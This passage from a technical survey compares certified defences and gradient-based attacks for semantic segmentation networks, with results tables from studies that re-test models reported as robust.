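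Training also takes longer, because the software must recompute the restricted weights after every update. The Lipschitz network took 2.36 times as long per step as the ordinary one with batches of 30 small images, and 1.09 times as long with batches of 100, since the extra work does not depend on the number of images.

Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their Lipschitz networks cannot match smoothed models that use many noisy copies or a diffusion model. Smoothing will probably give higher certified accuracy when a minute or more is available per image, but only the Lipschitz networks are currently fast enough for video.

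## Guarantees for small verified networks, patches and random perturbations

Certificates from smoothing and from Lipschitz networks hold for every perturbation up to a stated l2 size, and both methods work on full street scenes. Researchers also use "certified" and "verified" for other kinds of guarantees. Some hold for every perturbation in a set, but only for tiny networks. Others cover a visible patch, perturbations drawn at random, or an average over many images. The quickest way to tell these guarantees apart is to look for an attack that could succeed without making the claim false.

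### Computing every output a network can produce

Reachability analysis takes a set of images and computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) extended it from image classifiers to segmentation in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. Their toolbox, described in *NNV*, represents each set as a "star set", which consists of a central image, a list of directions in which it may move, and linear limits on how far. Linear layers turn one star set into another with little computation.

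The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Suppose that, over the set, the input z to one ReLU ranges from −1 to 3. An exact method has to split the set at zero for every such ReLU, which soon becomes infeasible. An approximate method instead encloses the ReLU's outputs in a triangle whose upper edge is the line 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. The resulting set contains all real outputs and some impossible ones, so the proofs are valid but may be loose. Finding the range of each ReLU's input requires solving small optimization problems. Tran and colleagues let the user skip a chosen percentage of them, which makes the analysis faster but the output set larger.

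At the last layer, the method lists for each pixel the classes that could have the highest score. A pixel is provably robust if the list contains only the correct class. If the list contains several classes, the pixel's status is unknown, because some of them may come from outputs the network cannot produce. The robustness value is the share of pixels that are provably robust. Like SegCertify's count, it treats each pixel separately.

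The images in these experiments are very small. *Benchmark*, by Pal, Lee and Johnson, uses handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and scenes of 64 × 84 pixels with up to three digits. In its sample test on 100 single digits, the attacker could darken at most five bright pixels by one of 255 grey levels. On average, the method proved more than 783.8 of the 784 pixels robust. For the given network and digit, this guarantees that the network labels each proven pixel correctly on every image the attacker is allowed to produce. But the largest allowed perturbation has an l2 norm of only 0.009, and the guarantee does not cover an attack that darkens a pixel by two levels or brightens one.

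Memory is the main obstacle to verifying networks on larger images. A star set needs at least one direction for each input value that can change independently, and each direction has as many entries as the layer has outputs. If every pixel of a 64 × 84 image can change and there are 11 classes, the directions at the last layer take about 1.3 gigabytes. For a colour image of 720 × 960 pixels and 12 classes, they would take about 69 terabytes. ReLUs add further directions.

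Hashemi and colleagues tried NNV and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and 512 gigabytes of main memory. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) moves the computation for three-dimensional medical scans to graphics processors, because a direct implementation scales poorly. Tran and colleagues used few ReLU layers and average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, to obtain accurate networks that are easier to verify.

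### Patches that may contain anything

An attacker may put a printed sticker in front of the camera instead of slightly altering the whole image. Changing every value by 0.5 in a patch that covers 1% of a 1024 by 1024 image gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 89, hundreds of times the budgets in the smoothing and Lipschitz experiments. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) certifies segmentation against one rectangular patch that may appear anywhere and contain anything. The method works with an existing segmentation network without retraining it and provides two guarantees, recovery and detection.

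For recovery, the patch must not change the label. The method cuts the image into vertical strips as wide as the patch and produces five versions of the image, each showing every fifth strip and hiding the rest. An inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of a picture, reconstructs the hidden four fifths. The segmentation network labels all five reconstructions, and each pixel gets the majority label. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can change at most two of the five votes. If all five votes agree at a pixel, at least three stay the same, and the pixel keeps its label regardless of the patch's position or content. The same argument also applies from the attacked image to the clean one, so unanimous votes on a received image guarantee that a patch did not change the label. The guarantee does not cover two stickers, which could change four votes, or a faint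 perturbation of the whole image, which could change all five.

Detection keeps the network's ordinary labels and adds an alarm for each pixel. Each mask hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap so that some mask hides the entire patch wherever it sits. If the patch is 10 pixels wide and the masks are 50 wide, a new mask must start at least every 41 pixels. A pixel passes without an alarm if its ordinary label matches its label in every masked and reconstructed version of the image. A pixel that passes on both the clean and the attacked image is guaranteed to have the same label on both, because one masked version hides the patch completely and is therefore identical for the two images.

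An attacker can still set off the alarm across the whole image, which may be enough to stop a car. A less obvious gap arises when the inpainting network replaces a hidden pedestrian with road. The versions then disagree, so the pedestrian's pixels raise an alarm even on the clean image. If a patch makes the segmentation network label those pixels as road in every version, the alarm disappears and the pedestrian is missed. The guarantee allows this because it covers only pixels that raise no alarm on the clean image.

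The table gives the results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on the 2,000 validation images of ADE20k. Certified recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the network labels correctly with a certificate. "Large classes" are those that fill more than 20% of the images in which they appear, such as road and sky.

| Measure | Recovery, patch of 0.5% | Detection, patch of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU without an attack | 24.92 | 53.08 |
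| Pixels both certified and correct | 46.22% | 63.55% |
| Certified recall, mean over all classes | 12.98% | 32.55% |
| Certified recall, mean over large classes | 41.26% | 57.33% |
| Correct pixels that raise a false alarm | does not apply | 20.04% |

Recovery loses more than half of the clean mIoU because the network must label images that are four fifths reconstructed. Detection avoids this loss, but its false alarms are more frequent than the last row suggests. Yatsura and colleagues define the false alarm rate as a fraction of correctly labelled pixels, but the false alarms and certified pixels add up to 83.6% with either vertical or horizontal masks, as expected if both were shares of all pixels. In that case, about one in four correctly labelled pixels raises a false alarm.

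Recall over all classes is low because a patch can cover small objects completely, and no method can recover a label when nothing of the object is visible. When Yatsura and colleagues ran a Swin transformer directly on masked images, without inpainting, its mIoU on 200 images was 0.42 out of 100, but it certified 28% of the pixels correctly.

On five data-centre GPUs, the whole validation set took 1.2 hours for recovery and two hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 seconds of GPU time per image. Recovery got steadily worse as the patch grew to 2% of the image, while detection scores stayed high up to 5%. Both methods need an upper limit on patch size to be set in advance.

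### Perturbations drawn at random

Hashemi and colleagues can handle large networks because they only run them and don't analyse their layers. They use conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses earlier values to predict where a new one will fall. In its simplest form, the method works as follows for one image and one perturbation budget.

1. Draw random perturbations within the budget, run the network on each perturbed image, and compute a centre and a typical spread for every logit.
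2. Draw m new perturbations. For each one, record a single score, the largest deviation of any logit from its centre, measured in units of that logit's spread.
3. Sort the m scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as the limit. This gives every logit a range.
4. Count a pixel as robust if its original class has the highest score for all values within the ranges.

The third parameter, ε, is the share of random perturbations that may push some logit out of its range. (Here it is a probability, whereas elsewhere ε is the perturbation budget.) The confidence that the true share is no larger than ε is

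$$\delta_2 = 1 - \mathrm{betacdf}_{1-\epsilon}(\ell,\, m+1-\ell),$$

where betacdf is the cumulative beta distribution. In the main experiments m is 8,000, ℓ is 7,999 and ε is 0.001, so only one sampled score lies above the limit. If more than one perturbation in 1,000 violated the ranges, 8,000 draws would produce at least eight violations on average, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 0.3%. The confidence is therefore 99.7%. Because each score already covers every pixel, the method needs no Bonferroni or Holm correction.

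The claim is that, with 99.7% confidence, a perturbation drawn at random from the chosen distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of leaving the labels of all the robust pixels unchanged. A gradient-based attack does not choose its perturbation at random, so it can flip all of these pixels without contradicting the claim.

Such an attack can be too rare for sampling to find. For example, a full-size Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values, and a pixel's label might flip once the image moves by 1% of the l2 budget in one particular direction. A perturbation drawn uniformly from the budget typically moves only 1/2,508 of the budget in that direction, because it spreads over 6.3 million directions. Reaching 1% would be a deviation of about 25 standard deviations, which no feasible number of draws would produce. The pixel would therefore count as robust under sampling, even though an attacker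 could flip its label with 1% of the budget.

This explains the striking comparison with smoothing that Hashemi and colleagues report for HRNetV2 on 200 Cityscapes images. The smoothing figures come from Anani and colleagues. The last column uses 921 samples and a required probability of 99%.

| l2 budget | SegCertify, abstentions | AdaptiveCertify, abstentions | Random perturbations, pixels not proved robust |
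|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

Increasing the budget almost fivefold barely changes the last column. At a budget of 0.82, a typical random perturbation changes each value by less than a tenth of one grey level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase it. The low figures probably show only that the network is unaffected by imperceptible noise. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ, and they propose a variant for worst-case distributions as future work. *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the NNV toolbox, repeats the comparison without this caveat and recommends the random method when reachability analysis is too computationally demanding.

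The guarantee can be useful for a known source of random disturbance, such as sensor noise, provided that the samples follow the real noise. The more elaborate version of the method encloses the sampled outputs in a convex shape and applies the conformal step only to the remaining error. It took 18 minutes per image on average for street scenes of 720 × 960 pixels. The guarantee can also be quite conservative. On one of these images, a million new perturbations produced only about three violations, although the guarantee allowed 1,000.

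### Guarantees that hold on average over images

The single-run proxy in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* has a marginal guarantee, which covers the worst perturbation but averages over images. A simple proxy approves a prediction when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets using a sample of clean images. The threshold must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,I[f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)] \cdot \mathrm{cert}(\tilde{x})\,\big] \le \alpha,$$

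where x is a clean image, x̃ is any perturbed version of it within the budget, f gives the label, and cert equals 1 if the proxy approves. With α = 0.05, an attacker can obtain approval for a changed label on at most 5% of images on average, provided that the clean images come from the same source as the sample. The average also runs over possible samples, so the rate for one particular sample can be higher.

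On ImageNet, with an l2 budget of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of the images, whereas smoothing with 1,950 noisy copies certified 70%. The 5% limit applies to all images, so up to 9% of the approved ones could have a changed label. The method still needs 50 runs to choose the label by majority vote, so the whole process takes about 1/39 as much computation as smoothing.

The attacker may also choose which images to attack. If wheelchair users appear in 3% of a camera's images, an attack could succeed and pass the proxy's check on every one of those images without violating the 5% guarantee.

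## Attacking many pixels at once

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case score, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds. The strongest are white-box attacks, which use the network's weights to compute how each pixel value affects the output.

### Projected gradient descent on the summed loss

Most white-box attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The evaluator needs a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. For pixel i it is $L_i = -\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the pixel's true class. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

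$$X^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(X^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X \textstyle\sum_i L_i\big)\Big).$$

For each colour value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the summed loss, and the attack moves the value by α in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. For example, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at 100/255 reaches 108/255 after four steps if the gradient stays positive, and stops there.

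Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so doubling the whole loss doesn't change the step. Every colour value influences many pixels' labels but can move only one way at each step, so its direction depends on how much each pixel contributes to the loss relative to the others.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

Raising an image classifier's loss brings an attack closer to flipping its single label, and the attack ends once that label flips. In segmentation, the loss is summed over pixels, so it can keep rising at pixels that are already wrong without causing new errors. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.01 at pixel A, which is already wrong, and 0.9 at pixel B, which is still right. Reducing A's probability to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the summed loss but changes no label. Reducing B's to 0.4, with a rival class at 0.6, flips B's label but adds only 0.8.

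Croce and colleagues make this precise with bounds on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits u of one pixel:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p).$$

Here K is the number of classes and p is the probability of the true class. Both bounds grow as p falls. With 21 classes, the gradient has a length between 0.10 and 0.33 for a confidently correct pixel (p = 0.9) and between 1.01 and 1.40 for a confidently wrong one (p = 0.01).

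The imbalance gets worse as the attack succeeds. Suppose 90 of 100 pixels are already wrong with p = 0.01, ten are still right with p = 0.9, and one rival class has all the remaining probability at each pixel. The ten correct pixels supply about 1% of the summed gradient lengths, although they are the only ones left to flip. The bounds cover only the gradients at the logits, so the effect on the image also depends on how strongly each logit responds to each colour value. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed the same imbalance during real attacks, where the loss of the wrong pixels dominated the total.

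### Changing the weight of each pixel

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss of correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of wrong pixels by λ, where

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

at step t of T. In a run of 100 steps, wrong pixels count for nothing in step 1. Correct pixels still have three times their weight in step 51, and the weights are almost equal at the end. Setting λ to zero throughout looks simpler, but Gu and colleagues found that it works poorly. If the updates ignore a fooled pixel, later steps may accidentally restore its correct label.

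Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to switching a pixel's weight abruptly according to whether it is classified correctly. The weight jumps when the predicted label flips, which makes the direction of the updates fluctuate, and the return to equal weights gradually removes the benefit of weighting. Their attack instead uses a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the pixel's vector of class probabilities and the vector that has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. This equals $p/\|\mathbf{p}\|_2$, the true class's probability divided by the length of the probability vector. It is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one.

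A smooth weight also works for outputs that are not simply correct or incorrect, which SegPGD cannot handle directly. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a network for optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames, and tried to make it report no motion anywhere. For this targeted attack, they weighted each pixel by one minus its similarity to the target, so the pixels furthest from the target counted most. After 40 steps, more pixels were close to the target than with plain PGD.

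Masked cross-entropy gives correctly classified pixels a weight of 1 and misclassified pixels a weight of 0, which is SegPGD with λ fixed at zero. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that fooled pixels can revert, but in their comparison of five single attacks this loss produced the lowest pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 settings. They conjecture that a large budget pushes most fooled pixels so far into the wrong class that they rarely revert. At small budgets, many pixels stay near the decision boundary, and a loss that keeps some weight on them does better.

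The Jensen-Shannon loss is of that kind. It measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label and, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit. From the derivative that Croce and colleagues give, its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$w(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\ln\frac{1+p}{p},$$

which shrinks to zero as p does. Against a classifier this would be a defect, because a confidently wrong prediction produces no gradient. It is also a defect in training, where the wrong pixels are the ones that need correcting. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

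These losses target pixel accuracy. For mIoU, Croce and colleagues derive a loss from their upper bound on the metric. It divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by $N_c$, the number of pixels in its true class. They count $N_c$ on the training images so that the attack uses no test-set information. If background covers 74% of the pixels and birds cover 1%, a bird pixel gets 74 times the weight of a background pixel. This balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 settings.

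### TsallisPGD and the position of the gradient peak

TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses that one parameter q controls:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 0 it is 1 − p. For any q, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$, so a lower q gives less weight to pixels that are already wrong.

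The weight alone does not determine which pixels steer the attack, because the cross-entropy gradient that it multiplies is small for confidently correct pixels. The lower bound on the squared length of the product is proportional to $p^{2(1-q)}(1-p)^2$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the probability at which the bound is largest:

$$p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.33 for q = 0.5. At q = 1 it moves to 0, which is the same weakness cross-entropy has. The formula gives the peak of a bound, so it is only a guide to the actual gradient.

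Matyasko and colleagues found no single q that was best for every dataset, model and budget, so they increase q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. The attack begins with pixels the network labels correctly with fairly high confidence and moves on to less certain ones. They picked this schedule from six candidates on held-out images and then used it everywhere. The table compares the weights for a pixel whose remaining probability belongs to one rival class.

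| Loss | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.1 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| CosPGD | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon (scaled to 1 at p = 1) | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| TsallisPGD, first step (q = −2) | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

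*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces EroSeg, which first attacks pixels that the model classifies correctly with confidence below 0.8. It then raises this threshold, on the theory that errors spread from low-confidence pixels to their neighbours. The threshold reaches 0.91 after one step and 0.996 after five, so from then on the loss is close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on foreground objects. EroSeg produced a lower mIoU than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD in runs of up to 50 steps. The paper does not compare it with masked cross-entropy or with longer runs, so how it compares with the strongest attacks is unknown.

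### Starting with a budget that is too large

A better loss doesn't help if the search gets stuck. Croce and colleagues found that this sometimes happened with every loss they tried, even though accuracy fell to zero at larger budgets. They therefore start with a budget larger than the permitted ε and reduce it in stages. A run of 300 steps spends 90 steps at 2ε, 90 at 1.5ε and 120 at ε. At each change, they project the perturbation onto the smaller budget. For ε = 12/255, the first two stages use 24/255 and 18/255, but the perturbation used for the final result never exceeds 12/255.

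The attack takes its steps with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size when progress stalls. APGD detects stalls by tracking a loss that should rise as the attack improves, but a masked loss can drop whenever a pixel becomes misclassified and leaves the sum. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. With the same total number of steps, shrinking the budget almost always lowered accuracy more than one long run at a constant budget or three shorter runs from different random starts. The difference was largest at 12/255.

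### Searching for the smallest perturbation

*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) introduced ALMAProx, which fixes the errors the attack must cause and minimizes the size of the perturbation. Each pixel adds one constraint, that its true class must not have the highest score, so a Cityscapes image has about two million constraints.

The attack gives each pixel its own penalty and adjusts it during the search. Each step changes the image to reduce the penalties, then shrinks the largest changes while keeping the image valid. Flipping the hardest pixels would require a large perturbation of the whole image, so the attack gradually drops the most difficult 1%. It succeeds when 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified. At 500 steps per image, attacking the largest model on the 500 Cityscapes validation images took about 24 hours,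 or nearly three minutes per image.

On Cityscapes, ALMAProx reached this level of damage on every image for a DeepLabV3+ without adversarial training, with no perturbation larger than 0.55/255. An older attack needed 8/255 to succeed on about three quarters of the images. The median size for ALMAProx was 0.24/255. If the original is an ordinary 8-bit image, saving the altered version in the same format removes a perturbation this small, because rounding to the nearest of the 256 levels erases any change below half a level. Rony and colleagues list this as a limitation. It matters for an attacker who has to supply an image file, but less for comparison with a certificate, which also covers images whose values fall between the levels.

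ALMAProx is much weaker against adversarially trained models. Croce and colleagues compared it with their own attacks on 160 PASCAL VOC images, using ALMAProx's own criterion. The methods were about equally strong on an ordinary model. On an adversarially trained model, ALMAProx failed for 77% of the images to mislabel 99% of the pixels with a perturbation of at most 32/255, whereas masked cross-entropy with APGD succeeded on all of them in fewer steps.

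### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Since no single loss is always best, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) by Croce and colleagues runs once with each of masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon loss. Each run takes 300 steps with the shrinking budget, for a total of 900 forward and backward passes per image. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging result on each image, so an image left with accuracies of 40%, 35% and 52% counts as 35%.

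SEA uses the greedy search for mIoU because mIoU depends on all the images together. Three attacks on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC give 3¹⁴⁴⁹ possible selections, but the search takes little time because it needs only the stored pixel counts for each image and attack. It may miss the worst selection, but the result is still an upper bound on robust mIoU, since the attacker could use the perturbations in any selection.

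SEA generally computes accuracy and mIoU from different selections of perturbed images, so an attacker could not necessarily achieve both scores at once. Two papers may also report different SEA scores for the same model because the attack has more than one version. Halmosi and colleagues used an earlier version with four losses, including one that lowers the true class's logit after rescaling the logits.

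### One model, many scores

Croce and colleagues trained a segmentation network, UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, on attacked images with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. It labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean PASCAL VOC images. The table gives its accuracy and mIoU from two studies at a budget of 12/255. Matyasko and colleagues used the same optimiser, APGD with the shrinking budget, for every attack.

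| Attack | Croce and colleagues, accuracy / mIoU | Matyasko and colleagues, accuracy / mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not reported | 53.1 / 23.2 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 / 26.4 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 / 15.8 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 / 15.1 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 / 10.3 | 31.5 / 10.1 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9 / 6.7 | not reported |
| TsallisPGD | not reported | 30.7 / 9.7 |
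| SEA | 28.1 / 5.5 | not reported |

In the middle column, the same model still classifies 56.6% of pixels correctly under CosPGD, 45.3% under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA. Testing with CosPGD alone would therefore overstate the model's robust accuracy by a factor of at least two.

CosPGD is weak in that column mostly because of its optimiser, not its loss. Croce and colleagues had no published code for CosPGD or SegPGD, so they wrote their own versions and ran them with ordinary fixed-step PGD, while their new losses used APGD and the shrinking budget. In the last column, where every loss uses the same optimiser, CosPGD is 22 points stronger and slightly ahead of SegPGD.

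Agnihotri and colleagues reran both attacks on this model inside SEA's code and found a further cause of the gap. CosPGD reduced accuracy to 34.6% when it computed its weights with a softmax, but only to 47.4% with a sigmoid, which converts each logit separately and which Croce and colleagues had used. For example, if a misclassified pixel has a logit of 2 for its true class and logits of 5 and 1 for the other classes, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.05 and the sigmoid gives it 0.58, so the sigmoid version still puts substantial weight on a pixel that is already wrong. Roughly nine of the 22 points therefore come from the optimiser and 13 from the choice between softmax and sigmoid.

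The loss still matters when the optimiser is the same. Plain cross-entropy leaves 53.1% of pixels correct, while TsallisPGD leaves 30.7%. The repaired losses are within eight points of one another. Across 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank for both accuracy and mIoU, although other attacks were stronger in five combinations on accuracy and eight on mIoU.

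A single 300-step run of TsallisPGD leaves accuracy within three points of SEA's with a third of the computation, but it leaves mIoU four points higher because it does not weight the classes. Matyasko and colleagues also combined several runs with fixed values of q, choosing among them as SEA does, which left an accuracy of 27.2% and an mIoU of 7.3%. The accuracy is slightly lower than SEA's, but plain cross-entropy left 52.4% in that experiment instead of 53.1%, so a difference of less than a point is weak evidence.

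The choice of attack matters less at small budgets. At 4/255, the budget used in training, CosPGD left 89.0% of pixels correct and SEA left 88.6%. At 8/255, the figures were 77.8% and 71.7%. A weak attack can therefore nearly match a stronger one at the training budget and still overestimate robustness at a larger one.

### Where the search can fall short

All these attacks depend on gradients, but some models have misleading or near-zero gradients even though damaging perturbations exist, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if a network rounds its input to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel value usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot find a direction and the model looks robust. The majority vote of a smoothed model causes a similar problem because a vote count has no useful gradient.

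AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, because some defences mask gradients. SEA has no such attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of those defences. They consider masking uncommon in adversarially trained models. Their results support this, since their own models' accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, which would be unlikely if the gradients were uninformative.

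*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) presented the first black-box attack on segmentation that uses only the predicted labels. The attack finds perturbations by random search, and the paper tested it on five models from Cityscapes and ADE20k. *SegPAR* (2026) also uses only the labels but changes a small number of pixels, so its result does not bound performance under an l-infinity budget over the whole image.

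An attacker can also compute the perturbation on one model and apply it to another, as *SegTrans* (2025) does. This works well between similar models without adversarial training. Agnihotri and colleagues used perturbations from a PSPNet to reduce a DeepLabV3's mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 76.2% to 1.7%. It works poorly against a robust model. On ADE20k, Croce and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained transformer, which had 69.1% clean accuracy, with perturbations of up to 12/255. Perturbations from an ordinary version of the model reduced its accuracy to 68.3%, those from another adversarially trained version reduced it to 57.4%, and SEA reduced it to 8.9%. If the transferred perturbations had done more damage than SEA, that would have suggested masked gradients.

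There is also no proof that a search has found the worst perturbation. Croce and colleagues report that running 500 steps instead of 300 lowers the score by only about 0.1 points, and that the result at 12/255 varies by about 0.2 points between random starts. Both checks are useful, but a search can be stable and still be far from the minimum. Masked cross-entropy alone was almost as stable, at 31.5% with a variation of 0.3, yet adding the other two losses lowered accuracy by another three points.

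Trying a different kind of attack is therefore more informative than running the same one for longer. Halmosi and colleagues added two attacks of their own that use a different optimiser, Adam. One of them reduces the cosine similarity between the logits and the true label. None of their ten attacks was the strongest on every model they tested.

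## Re-testing segmentation models that were reported robust

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images. In early reports on segmentation, however, adversarially trained models scored almost as well as ordinary ones on clean images and also seemed to keep part of their performance under attack. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the attacks used in those reports were too weak, so they re-tested the models with their ten attacks.

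### Twenty-two models against ten attacks

The study covers 22 models from four training methods. DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training), which Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021, was the first method designed for segmentation. PGD-AT is the simpler baseline from the same paper, and SegPGD-AT trains on images from the SegPGD attack. As published, all three use training batches that are half attacked images and half clean ones. Halmosi and colleagues also trained versions of PGD-AT and SegPGD-AT on attacked images only. The last two models come from Croce and colleagues, whose PIR-AT method uses only attacked images.

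The table gives clean and attacked scores on PASCAL VOC, in percent. Every attack had an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and the attacked scores use the most damaging attack on each image. The first six models are PSPNets, and the PIR-AT model is a UPerNet with the "Tiny" backbone.

| Training | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU (CmIoU) | Image-wise mIoU (NmIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85 → 0.00 | 68.87 → 0.00 | 70.70 → 0.00 |
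| DDC-AT | 91.42 → 0.00 | 67.53 → 0.00 | 69.32 → 0.00 |
| PGD-AT, half attacked | 91.23 → 0.51 | 66.73 → 0.06 | 68.46 → 0.12 |
| SegPGD-AT, half attacked | 88.19 → 0.19 | 51.59 → 0.02 | 55.76 → 0.05 |
| PGD-AT, all attacked | 79.26 → 39.25 | 24.31 → 5.37 | 37.01 → 11.35 |
| SegPGD-AT, all attacked | 79.12 → 46.15 | 23.27 → 5.88 | 36.10 → 13.31 |
| PIR-AT | 92.75 → 71.84 | 72.09 → 32.79 | 74.07 → 13.20 |

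Every model trained on half-clean batches falls to about zero on all three scores, and the same happens on Cityscapes. Halmosi and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that ruins a prediction. Ordinary models resist perturbations up to about 0.25/255, and DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT up to about 0.5/255, so the training did have an effect, but one smaller than a single grey level (1/255).

Croce and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about DDC-AT. At a budget of only 2/255, their attack ensemble SEA left DDC-AT's PASCAL VOC model with 0.2% of pixels correct. The older attacks were weaker: SegPGD left 3.9% correct and CosPGD left 7.1%.

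The evidence on SegPGD-AT is a little less direct, because nobody has re-tested the network behind its best published result on PASCAL VOC. That network was trained with seven attack steps per image and scored an mIoU of 17.0 at 8/255 against 100 steps of SegPGD. Its weights are not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own models with the published code, apparently with three attack steps.

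The original evaluations of DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT cut each image into overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where the tiles overlap, which raises the scores. On clean images they also averaged in the prediction for a mirrored copy. Halmosi and colleagues used stronger attacks and also dropped both steps, attacking and scoring whole images. They report that they could reproduce the published values when they restored the steps.

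### What fully attacked batches cost

Training on attacked images alone makes models harder to attack but much less accurate on clean images, a trade-off that seemed absent from the earlier reports. On PASCAL VOC, it cuts the PSPNet's clean CmIoU to about a third of the ordinary model's. On Cityscapes, the SegPGD-AT version labels 69.84% of pixels correctly under attack, but its CmIoU under attack is only 20.29%. On clean images, its CmIoU is 31.19%, less than half the ordinary network's 66.28%.

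Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the share of attacked images is the most decisive factor, but other training choices also matter. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on images perturbed with two attack steps. The model reached 93.4% on clean images and 2.6% at a budget of 4/255. The training worked only with more attack steps, many more epochs or a better starting point.

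### Starting from a robust classifier

PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training) starts training from better weights. A segmentation network consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into labels. Engineers usually copy the backbone's weights from a classifier trained on ImageNet, which normally has no robustness to even tiny perturbations. Croce and colleagues copied the weights of an adversarially trained classifier instead and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

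The next table shows how this affects a UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, with each result given as pixel accuracy and mIoU under SEA. Training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, so the cost column gives the number of ordinary epochs that would take the same time.

| Backbone start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
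| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

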